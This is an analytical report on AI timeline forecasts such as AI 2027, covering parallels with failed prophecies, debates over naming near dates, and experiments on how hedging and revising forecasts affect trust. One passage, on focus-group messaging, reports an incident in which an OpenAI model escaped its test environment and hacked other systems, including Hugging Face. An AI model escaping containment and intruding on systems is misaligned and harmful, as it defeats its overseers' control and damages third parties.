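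Even the launch post for AI 2027 uses the language of prophecy. Astral Codex Ten introduced Kokotajlo by saying that the world "delights in thwarting would-be prophets". It then said of his 2021 predictions for the next five years, "He got it all right", but immediately took this back and listed some mistakes. For instance, Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that he has consistently denied that AI 2027 is a prophecy, while Gary Marcus has dismissed his darker scenarios as speculative fiction.

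Critics' case is strongest on how believers explain a failed prediction. Melton credits Zygmunt with identifying three ways groups adapt, and each has a counterpart in AI forecasting.

| Explanation | Religious example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The date was wrong | Some Millerites moved the date to 1854 | The forecaster publishes a later median |
| Something intervened | Martin's group had spread enough light to stop the flood | Warnings persuaded people to slow AI down |
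| It happened, but not visibly | Christ entered the heavenly temple in 1844 | AGI is already here, under a looser definition |

All three AI explanations are tempting because they could be true. An outsider can test them against the probabilities, conditions and definition that the forecaster published beforehand. Edson's explanation cannot be tested, because nobody can check whether Christ moved from one part of heaven to another.

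AI forecasters also differ from Martin and Miller in how they make their forecasts. The AI 2027 team gives probabilities, while Martin's followers were told to expect a flood on a particular day. Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates both earlier and later before 2027 began, while Miller's two revisions both made the date later. AI forecasters also rely partly on evidence that skeptics can examine, such as test scores, company revenue and METR's measurements. Anyone who thinks the forecasts are wrong can use the same data to argue for a different date, which was not possible with the messages Martin said she received from space.

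Festinger's conditions fit AI safety only in part. Some people in the field are deeply convinced, have built their careers around the risk and spend much of their time with others who agree. But Festinger also required that events clearly refute the belief and that believers recognize this. A year without the predicted event can't refute a 40% forecast, so the theory gives no reason to expect believers to become more fervent.

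Stating a forecast as a probability is less of a safeguard if followers don't take in the probability. In the discussion below *Consider chilling out in 2028*, the essayist argued that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either nothing or a certainty. If so, a careful forecaster's followers may believe something much closer to a prophecy than the forecaster does. Probabilistic forecasts are also harder to disprove than religious prophecies with firm dates. Martin's followers could see on 21 December that she had been wrong, but someone who believes a 40% forecast may never reach such a moment.

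A resemblance to millenarian movements doesn't make the forecasts false. People can join a movement for emotional reasons and still be right about the danger, because their motives don't change the evidence about AI systems. But the resemblance is a good reason to check whether members would notice if they were wrong.

If the religious record applies at all, it suggests that an uneventful 2027 would make AI safety groups smaller and less able to recruit, rather than more fanatical. Loosely attached members would probably leave first, as they did in Martin's group. Those who stayed would mostly keep their general worry about AI but drop the date, much as the Laugheads kept their belief in UFOs. The remaining group might also look more convinced than before because its less committed members had left, even if no individual's belief had grown.

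### A proposal to reconsider in 2028

*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that the community agree in advance to stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the start of 2028 feels basically like mid-2025. The essay compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls to a chosen level. Investors place the order in advance because they may not want to sell when the price falls.

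The writer had been part of the community since 2011 and didn't think the danger was imaginary, but worried that talk about AI had come to resemble a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise for ever while repeating itself. In such talk, AGI would always be just around the corner and things would always be getting worse. The writer explains this by suggesting that some people may be expressing early emotional pain through their fears about the world. That is speculation, and the writer concedes that it would be hard to disprove.

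The essay argues that for about two decades the community's main strategy has been to frighten people into action. It says fear makes sense when people must escape a burning house at once, but if the house is slowly sinking into quicksand, years of fear will leave them exhausted and still in danger. It also blames prolonged fear for dishonest tactics and contempt for outsiders, and argues that people need a future to aim for as well as one to avoid.

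In the discussion, the writer asked whether the AI 2027 team had believed in their date or had picked one near enough to scare people, which might exhaust people and amount to crying wolf. Kokotajlo replied, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." By then he gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, about a year later than his estimate from the year before. He added that he was relieved to see his timelines lengthen, which they had not done between 2020 and 2024.

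His earlier forecasts support his answer to the charge of dishonesty, since his median had been 2027 for more than two years before publication. But the answer doesn't address exhaustion, because a sincere forecast can wear people out as much as an exaggerated one.

The main objection to the proposal was that 2028 is too early. One person replied that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, and that the plan would make no sense under about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Most of those people expected nothing terrible to have happened by 2028. The proposal's writer answered, "I honestly didn't know that." This suggests that even a long-standing member had formed an impression of the community's beliefs from its most prominent forecasts.

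Other people in the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed different schedules. One suggested 2032 or 2034, reasoning that companies would by then have found it much harder to keep increasing their computing power, so progress should have slowed if AGI hadn't arrived. Another preferred to watch for a specific sign, such as whether companies in 2027 and 2028 were starting to build training systems that draw five gigawatts. A third called working flat out until 2028 and then relaxing "exactly the wrong policy", because they thought most people should relax now and work harder as the danger gets closer.

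That last suggestion is sensible for anyone who expects AGI in the 2030s, but it is hard to follow if nobody knows when the danger will be close. Some people also don't pace themselves by a forecast. One participant who works 50 to 70 hours a week said that moving the date five years earlier or 15 years later would hardly change how hard they worked. Another replied that this was what people say before they burn out. Both relied mostly on personal experience.

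A community that concentrates on near dates also risks neglecting long-term work. One participant pointed out that even if everybody correctly believes AGI is likely within ten years, funders who each back only the most urgent projects will together leave no money for projects that would take 30 years to produce results. If AGI then takes 30 years, the community will have accomplished little with the extra time.

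The writer asked what people could observe by 2028 that would show emotion rather than evidence was driving their sense of doom. Nobody offered a convincing test. One person replied that timelines are only a secondary reason for pessimism, and that a delay is little evidence about how dangerous superintelligence will be when it arrives. If 2028 passes quietly, someone who fears superintelligence because it would be hard to control should feel that they have more time, but not that the problem has gone away.

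Events since mid-2025 have made 2028 a more useful date for some people than it was when the essay came out. Now that the AI 2027 team has moved its forecasts back to 2027, a quiet start to 2028 would count against them more, unless somebody had deliberately slowed development. But AI has improved so much since mid-2025 that the essay's own condition, that things feel basically as they did then, already looks unlikely to be met. The writer expected things to look steadily worse in any case, and hoped people could tell a real worsening from an imagined one. People can probably do that best by writing down now what they expect AI to be able to do by January 2028, and what would make them less worried.

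## Does a warning about AI need a near date?

If naming near dates can damage forecasters' credibility and exhaust their followers, AI safety advocates could stop doing it. Many reasons to worry about advanced AI don't depend on when it arrives. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, that is a problem whether it arrives in 2027 or 2045. But some advocates think that people put off dealing with a danger unless it is close, and that governments can't plan for it without knowing roughly how long they have.

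### How far AI 2027 reached

AI 2027 shows how much attention a near date can attract. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited its website within a few weeks. 80,000 Hours (2025), a non-profit that gives career advice, then made a video about it, which staff expected to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. It had 8.9 million by December. Including staff time, the video cost about 11 cents per hour of viewing. Their next video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, cost slightly more and got 2.7 million views.

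It is hard to say how much of this was due to the date, because nobody published the same scenario without a year for comparison. AI 2027 is also a dramatic story in which nearly everyone may die, and 80,000 Hours partly credits the presenter, the cinematic style and repeated changes to the video's title. But climate forecasts that stated no uncertainty had a larger online presence than those that did, which suggests that confident dates spread well. 80,000 Hours also says that it lacks good data on who watched its videos or whether viewers did anything differently afterwards.

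The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later he published an interview with Vice President JD Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). In the part that Mowshowitz reprints in *AI #117*, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up under the control of Chinese AI.

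Vance had evidently not adopted the scenario's timeline. He expected fairly slow economic change and no mass unemployment, and he worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots. But he left open the possibility of a pause, which was notable because three months earlier he had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Mowshowitz thought the answer was much better than he would have expected. It is impossible to tell from one interview whether the scenario, or the year in its title, influenced Vance's answer.

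Attention also doesn't make an issue a priority. Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, even if AI could hack on its own by then. They noted that climate change had just scored 1%.

### An experiment with three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether nearer dates make people more worried or more willing to support government action. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. One group was given the year 2026, another 2030 and the third 2060. The fourth group received no timeline.

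Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies.

The nearer dates generally made no difference. They did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found modestly more concern about technological unemployment than in the fourth group, which had not read one, but no difference in policy views. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss.

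Many advocates would expect roughly the opposite. Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. A danger people can picture in detail should feel more pressing, so the 2026 version should have caused the most worry.

Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible, but this is a guess because they did not test how credible people found each date. Someone who reads that AI will replace nurses in two years may dismiss the whole text. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey in Sweden, found that many people expected human-level AI to be more than 20 years away. If Americans thought the same, 2026 would have contradicted what they already believed.

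Finding a significant effect only for the 2060 text also doesn't show that the distant date worried people more than the near one. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.11 points on some scale and the 2026 text raised it by 0.07, each with a margin of error of 0.10. Only the first result would be statistically significant, but the difference between them, 0.04, would be well within the margin of error.

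The lack of an effect on policy views is more informative. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. An experiment of that size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups as small as 0.16 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang could have missed a slight effect of a nearer date, but probably not a large one.

It is less certain that this holds for warnings about AGI or an AI takeover. The experiment was about jobs, each person read one short text, and the AI systems of March 2024 were far weaker than today's. Warnings of any kind about automation may also have little effect. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) describes three earlier experiments by Zhang, in which telling people about automation did not increase support for preparing workers either. People may react more to automation itself than to warnings about it. *AI labor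 politics* cites research finding that the spread of industrial robots increased support for the far right and economic nationalism.

### What else makes people worry

No published experiment seems to have varied the date in a warning about AGI or a takeover. Two studies came fairly close, but neither compared one date with another. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), one group read articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk.

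Other research suggests that an example persuades people better than an expert's warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked into other systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

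These were focus groups, not a randomised experiment, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have helped. In the July groups, people supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, campaigners may not need to convince the public of any date to win support for safety rules.

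Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. They think AI 2027 is at a particular disadvantage because people underestimate exponential growth, so a story of accelerating AI progress feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. They didn't test the scenario itself, but their explanation fits Menon and Zhang's guess about credibility. Even the best themes may have limited effect, though, since Menon and Zhang's warnings were about jobs and didn't change anyone's policy views by much.

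### The case for leaving out the date

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, argued in the *MIT Technology Review* interviews that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". He compared AI to a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067, saying nobody would suggest waiting until 2066 to start thinking about it.

His argument is strong if preparation takes a long time. Suppose it takes 13 years to learn how to control advanced AI and agree on rules for it. Work that starts in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2039. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who have some of the longest timelines, gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. Starting in 2038 instead would raise the chance of finishing too late to about 50%. So even people who expect AGI around 2050 have good reason to start now.

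The comparison is weaker in other ways. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and agree on it, but AI researchers disagree about whether AI will be dangerous at all. The asteroid also has a precise arrival date, so governments would know they had about 40 years to build something to deflect it.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further than Russell. She argues that the risk of catastrophe has been "too high and too close" for at least two years, and that this is reason enough to pause the development of the most advanced models until it is safe. She thinks a campaigner's plans were too fragile if a new forecast changes them. She has seen people abandon projects that would produce results in 2029 and spend months looking for faster, worse ones. She also thinks timelines frighten newcomers and lead the public to quibble over a date instead of facing the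 danger, although she accepts that AI 2027 is useful for outreach.

Elmore's argument still relies on timing, because "too close" is a vague forecast. A pause also sacrifices less if the danger is near. If AI would not become dangerous until 2067, a pause starting now could deprive people of decades of better medicine and other benefits before it prevented any harm. Her argument would still hold after most revisions to the forecasts, such as from 2028 to 2032, but not after every one.

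Toner argues that even timelines described as long are now short. Arguing that human-level AI might arrive before 2050 used to take a great deal of evidence, but people now call a forecast long if it is a decade or two away. Marcus, a leading critic of near dates, agrees in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that society must work much harder on AI safety, and that 10 to 20 years is "not a lot". Advocates can therefore make their case without asking him to accept a forecast of 2027.

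This works only with people who accept the longer forecast. One reader of Toner's post replied that long timelines had become short mainly in the tech circles she knew. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they had laughed and said, "not in our lifetimes". An advocate would still have to argue about timing to persuade them.

### What a warning without a date leaves out

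The main reply to Elmore is that timing affects which work is worth doing. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. One takes two years and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and the other takes ten years and would cut it by 10. Each helps only if it finishes before AGI arrives. The table shows the expected benefit for two invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Chance AGI is over 2 years away | Chance AGI is over 10 years away | Expected benefit of 2-year project | Expected benefit of 10-year project |
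|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long timeline | 98% | 80% | 2.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Short timeline | 60% | 10% | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |

Both forecasters agree that AI is dangerous, but they should fund different projects. A funder can't choose between those projects based on a warning that gives no date.

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Mowshowitz quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, speaking in May 2025. She said that when the European Union negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that it now expected this "already next year". Her response was to make the next budget more flexible. Mowshowitz was unimpressed, but this is an example of a political leader connecting a date to spending.

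The AI 2027 team's latest proposal also depends on timing. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. On a podcast, Kokotajlo imagines an American president deciding on this in 2028 or 2029 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The world's computing power keeps growing, so if the agreement collapsed after some years, companies might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much. The plan therefore requires countries to destroy any data centres built under the agreement if it breaks down. Planners can't work out how large a problem the extra computing power would be without estimating when the race would have ended.

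A warning without a date is also hard to test. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Years without a catastrophe can't count against this claim, because nobody has built superintelligence. Readers can still judge the book's arguments, but this claim won't give Yudkowsky and Soares a track record that helps readers decide whether to trust them.

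By contrast, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. They also invited sceptics to bet against them. One sceptic bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Another offered to pay them $800 if AI 2027 turned out to be as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, in return for $100 if it did not. They would need only a one in nine chance of winning to break even on the second bet, so accepting it showed much less confidence than accepting the first.

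Finally, leaving out a date can mislead people. Since revising their forecasts in November 2026, the AI 2027 team have expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. If they told a minister only that AI might become dangerous some day, that would be true, but the minister might reasonably set up a three-year inquiry. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s would conceal much less by saying the same thing.

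How much a date helps therefore depends on the audience. The limited evidence gives campaigners no strong reason to include a near date in messages to the general public, who can support safety rules without one. Officials and funders have to decide what to do first, so they need to know what forecasters expect and how uncertain those forecasts are.

### Did near dates make the danger worse?

Marcus thinks warnings of imminent AGI have helped cause what they were meant to prevent. He argues that by telling everyone AI was about to change the world, "doomers" gave AI companies free publicity, made them rich on a promise they hadn't kept, and led the White House to believe the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He suspects that belief is partly why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, reacted so aggressively when Amodei refused to let it use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance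 and autonomous drones. Marcus also blames the warnings for drawing attention away from present harms, such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography.

The claim about investment is partly right, since investors do pay for the prospect of superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues mentioned in 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, was worth $30 billion and had never made a product. But investors were also hearing about imminent AGI from the heads of AI companies, who had much larger audiences than safety advocates and more to gain. Marcus doesn't identify any investment that the warnings caused. AI companies have also attracted money by selling products, and businesses are unlikely to buy a coding assistant because of a frightening forecast.

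The claim about a race with China is more plausible. If superintelligence is two years away and the first country to build it will dominate the rest, a country that pauses could lose everything, whereas one with 20 years to spare has time to wait. Vance gave almost this reason for doubting that the United States could pause, shortly after saying he had read a scenario in which China steals the leading American model. But the rivalry is older than *AI 2027*, and the United States had been restricting chip exports to China since 2022, so the scenario may have strengthened an existing fear but didn't create it. A near date can also be an argument for a deal, as it is in *AI 2040*.

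The Pentagon dispute is weak evidence because officials could want today's AI for surveillance and drones without believing any claims about AGI. The White House's renewed interest in AI safety in 2026 likewise followed a demonstration of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. The July and August focus groups heard about present harms involving jobs, privacy and children before they heard about catastrophe, so a campaign can at least cover both.

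Marcus also assumes that the near dates were hype. His essay quotes a passage he drafted in mid-2025, in which he calls it "laughable" to expect AI's main weaknesses to disappear within three years and says that AI can outcompete scientists only at menial work. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, so the second claim now looks wrong. But his argument about side effects doesn't depend on the forecasts being wrong, because an accurate forecast of AGI would give investors and rival governments even more reason to hurry.

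### Who gains from a short timeline?

A related charge is that people announce short timelines because they benefit from doing so. Company heads can raise money, campaigners can attract donations, and forecasters can win an audience. 80,000 Hours gained about 197,000 subscribers from its AI 2027 video. *Effective AI Outreach*, whose author was running an outreach experiment at the time, argues that because AGI may be near, people who can't do useful technical work within three to five years might do the most good through outreach.

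Someone who believed AGI was close might well take up outreach for that reason, so none of this shows that anyone was insincere. A better test is whether the people with the most to gain make the worst forecasts. In Todd's scorecard, company leaders were slightly too optimistic about AI progress, which fits the charge. But superforecasters, who mostly have nothing to sell, made larger errors in the other direction. A reader who ignored everyone with a financial interest would have had a worse picture of the 18 months Todd examined.

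In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates later and published the change, although this brought them mockery and made their best-known work look out of date. That is hard to explain if they were choosing dates for publicity. Their bets are weaker evidence of sincerity, because a few hundred dollars is trivial compared with the attention the scenario received.

Some people and companies also benefit from long timelines. A company that wants to avoid regulation gains if officials believe AGI is decades away, and a well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect. Readers can account for these interests by looking at each group's record. For company leaders, that means treating their forecasts as somewhat early, as Todd suggests, rather than dismissing them as sales talk.

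## Does admitting uncertainty or revising a forecast cost trust?

Forecasters who name a date must also decide how much doubt to admit and what to say if they change their minds. Many worry that a hedged forecast sounds weak and a revised one sounds like a mistake. Psychologists have tested both worries, mostly with sports results, snowstorms and official statistics. An audience can lose trust in a forecaster when it hears the forecast, when it hears a revision, or when it learns what happened, and stating uncertainty has different effects at each point.

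### Hearing the forecast

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of hedging. In four online experiments, 4,249 people read short texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some read only the figure, while others also read a numerical range or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. All participants then rated how much they trusted the figure and the people who produced it.

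The results use Cohen's *d*, which allows comparisons between experiments with different rating scales:

*d* = (average rating in one group − average rating in the other) / standard deviation

Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table pools the four experiments and compares each kind of hedge with no hedge.

| Hedge | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
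|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw no hedge will trust the number more than one who saw a range about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When the comparison is with someone who saw the verbal statement, the figure is about 65%. Giving a range slightly reduces trust in the number and barely affects trust in the source, while a vague admission of doubt reduces both more.

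The team also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw different versions of an article about unemployment. Those who saw a range noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and in the statisticians did not measurably fall. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people and found similar results. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

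Some of the ranges were very wide. In one text, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number did not fall significantly when people saw the range beside the best estimate, but it did when they saw the range alone. Adding only the word "estimated" did not significantly reduce trust either, but it also did not make people see the number as more uncertain.

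These experiments were about the present, and people may forgive uncertainty more easily when it concerns the future. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, reports 11 studies of forecasts with 4,806 participants. It distinguishes advisers who lack confidence from advice that is uncertain. Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but not to advisers who gave a range, stated a probability or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When participants chose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice included uncertainty. The one exception mentioned in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* is that participants disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably".

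An AI forecaster can therefore be confident while giving an uncertain forecast, for example by saying, "I have studied this for years, and I put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 30%." Saying "I'm not sure, but maybe 2027" is closer to what participants disliked, and it also gives the listener less information.

The same researchers then measured whether people act on advice, which ratings don't show. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn money for accurate predictions. In some studies, participants guessed the total points in an American football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45. Half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Everyone then chose whether to submit their own guess or the model's.

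In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Neither the width of the interval nor the quality of the advice made a difference. People may follow the advice more because an interval shows them when their own guess is unreasonable. Someone who had guessed 70 points would see that the model gave this a low probability. A minister who assumes AGI is 50 years away might react similarly to an interval that ends in 2045, though nobody in these studies was predicting anything that far ahead.

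Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappears when the situation is fairly certain, which is hardly true of AI.

The effect on trust also seems to depend on the kind of uncertainty. *Key topics in pandemic health risk communication* applies Gustafson and Rice's 2020 review of the experiments on this question to COVID-19. According to the paper, explaining technical uncertainty, such as the confidence interval around an infection rate, may increase trust, but telling the public that the science is unsettled and that experts disagree, as with early doubts about whether the virus spread through the air, may reduce it.

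AI timelines involve both a forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement among experts. A forecaster can give a careful probability and lose little trust, but the audience will soon find out that other experts' dates are decades later, and no single forecaster can resolve that disagreement with better wording.

### Changing the forecast

Weather forecasters also worry about looking inconsistent. In October 2016 they warned that historic winds would hit western Washington State on a Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly shrinking, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The storm moved further out to sea, and critics across the country called the warning a gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) use this case in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* to show how forecasters who avoid changing a forecast to look consistent can end up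 wrong.

Three experiments with psychology students at the University of Washington compared how much trust people lose when a forecast changes and when it is wrong. The students advised schools on whether to close for snow. For each storm, they saw forecasts made two days and one day ahead, made their decision, and then learned how much snow had fallen. The second forecast either repeated the first or changed it, and was either exactly right or two inches off. After each storm, the students rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

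| Experiment | Students analysed | Trust lost when the forecast changed (*d*) | Trust lost when it was wrong (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

In every experiment, being wrong reduced trust more than changing the forecast did. The gap was smallest in the third experiment, which is the fairest comparison because the changes and errors were all the same size and all crossed the six-inch limit for closing a school. Students gave an average trust rating of 3.21 to forecasters who changed their forecast and were right, and 3.11 to those who stuck to it and were wrong, which is not a statistically significant difference. In the first two experiments, the forecasters who changed and were right scored significantly higher.

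People will judge AI forecasters on their revisions for years before anyone learns the outcome, so the ratings students gave before they saw how much snow fell are more relevant. In those ratings, a changed forecast reduced trust by only 0.17, 0.24 and 0.39 standard deviations in the three experiments. The loss rarely grew as the same provider issued more changed forecasts.

One reason the revision reduced trust only slightly may be that the students treated the newer forecast as a replacement for the older one. In the first experiment, an extra inch in the second forecast raised their own estimates by 0.83 inches, while an extra inch in the first raised them by only 0.11. That makes sense for snow, because forecasts usually improve as a storm approaches. It is less clear that each new AI timeline is better than the last. AI 2027 moved its dates later and then earlier again within two years,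 and a reader could reasonably wonder which revision to believe.

*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) reports a later experiment in which students trusted a forecast more when it had changed more. The 398 students each made 130 decisions about whether to close schools, using real snow forecasts from historical records. Each extra inch of change reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by 7% or 8%, while each inch of error raised them by about 15%. Burgeno and Joslyn had expected changes to reduce trust. They suggest that a change alerted the students to uncertainty and made them more cautious, which was useful because they generally closed schools too rarely. The largest changes also tended to come when heavy snow was likely, so the students may have trusted those forecasts partly because they made the decision easy.

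The snow experiments suggest that revising a forecast reduces trust in the forecaster less than an error does, and sometimes doesn't reduce it at all. However, none of the students had seen newspapers mock a forecaster for changing a date, and nobody had based a career or a policy on the earlier forecast.

### Expecting the next change

When a forecaster revises a probability, people also expect the next revision to go in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, call this the trend effect.

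The two psychologists first reported the effect in five studies published in 2015. In one, 62 Norwegian students read about a fictional climate scientist who now predicted that the sea would rise 40 cm by 2100. Half read that she had earlier predicted 20 cm, and on average they expected her next forecast to be about 50 cm. The other half read that she had earlier predicted 60 cm, and on average they expected about 37 cm.

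In another study, 243 Americans read that the chance of about 3°C of warming by 2100 was now 70%, either up from 60% or down from 80%. About seven in ten expected the next forecast to move further in the same direction, and only one in ten expected it to stay at 70%. Telling people that a computer had produced the forecasts made little difference, so they weren't just assuming that a cautious scientist had adjusted too slowly.

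Yet 70% is the best guess, because an honest forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision would already have made it. (As explained earlier, this applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median year.)

The trend effect could make reports of lengthening AI timelines more damaging than the revisions themselves. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later in the nine months to January 2026, when it stood at December 2030. A reader who extended that trend would have expected his median to reach mid-2033 by the autumn. The 2030 date would already look out of date to that reader, and the danger would seem to be receding more than three times as fast as time was passing. By April, however, his forecasts were moving earlier.

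Hohle and Teigen later found that people expected forecasts to keep moving in the same direction even when the old and new forecasts came from different experts. A newspaper that compares one forecaster's old date with a colleague's new one, as some did with AI 2027, could therefore suggest a trend even if neither person had changed their mind. But the effect disappeared when people also saw an earlier forecast that broke the trend. For example, people who learned that a forecast had gone from 70% to 60% and back to 70% no longer expected it to keep rising. Showing the full history of someone's AI timelines might likewise keep readers from expecting a trend to continue, if the timelines had moved in both directions.

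The effect applies to revisions in either direction. The AI 2027 team has moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026, so some readers probably expect the next update to be earlier still, and would be wrong for the same reason.

Burgeno and Joslyn's snow experiments suggest that the effect may not be general. In their 2020 data, only 4% to 12% of the students' estimates went beyond the second forecast in the direction of the change. But the students estimated how much snow would fall, while Hohle and Teigen's participants guessed what an expert would say next. People may expect a forecaster to keep revising in the same direction without changing their own view of the event much. The students also had plenty of experience with snow forecasts, whereas few people have followed an AI timeline for long.

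Revising can also hurt a forecaster after the event. Hohle and Teigen found that when an event occurred, people judged a forecast that had dropped from 50% to 40% as less accurate than a single forecast of 40%. If AGI arrives in 2027, someone who in 2025 lowered their probability for that year may get less credit than someone who gave the lower figure all along, even though the first person's original forecast was closer to the truth.

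### Learning what happened

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested which ways of stating a probability best protect a forecaster's credibility when something improbable happens. In their first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. An expert said that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 km, or that there was a "20% likelihood" of this, or used both phrases, in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had travelled that far, and rated the expert again.

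The expert lost credibility with every wording, but least after saying "20% likelihood" and most after saying "unlikely". Putting the word before the number ("unlikely (20% likelihood)") was significantly worse than giving the number alone. The wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in how far credibility fell, after adjusting for participants' skill with numbers. In a second experiment with 243 people, about a flood or a forest fire, the expert again lost the most credibility after saying "unlikely".

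"Unlikely" probably does badly because people take it to mean that something will never happen. In related research, people saw a chart of possible flood distances and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to write a distance greater than any on the chart, but did not do this with numerical probabilities.

People judged an expert who had said "10–30% likelihood" about as harshly as one who had said 20%, and narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference in a third experiment with 246 people. The wording also had no clear effect on what people said they would do next, such as evacuating a city or paying for insurance. But Jenkins and colleagues cite an earlier study of forecasts about terrorist attacks, which found that people blamed forecasters less if they had given a range.

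Giving a clear number only partly protects a forecaster from losing trust. The expert who gave a 20% chance to an event that then happened had done nothing wrong, and should have gained trust compared with a rival who had said 5%. Participants had no rival for comparison and marked the expert down anyway.

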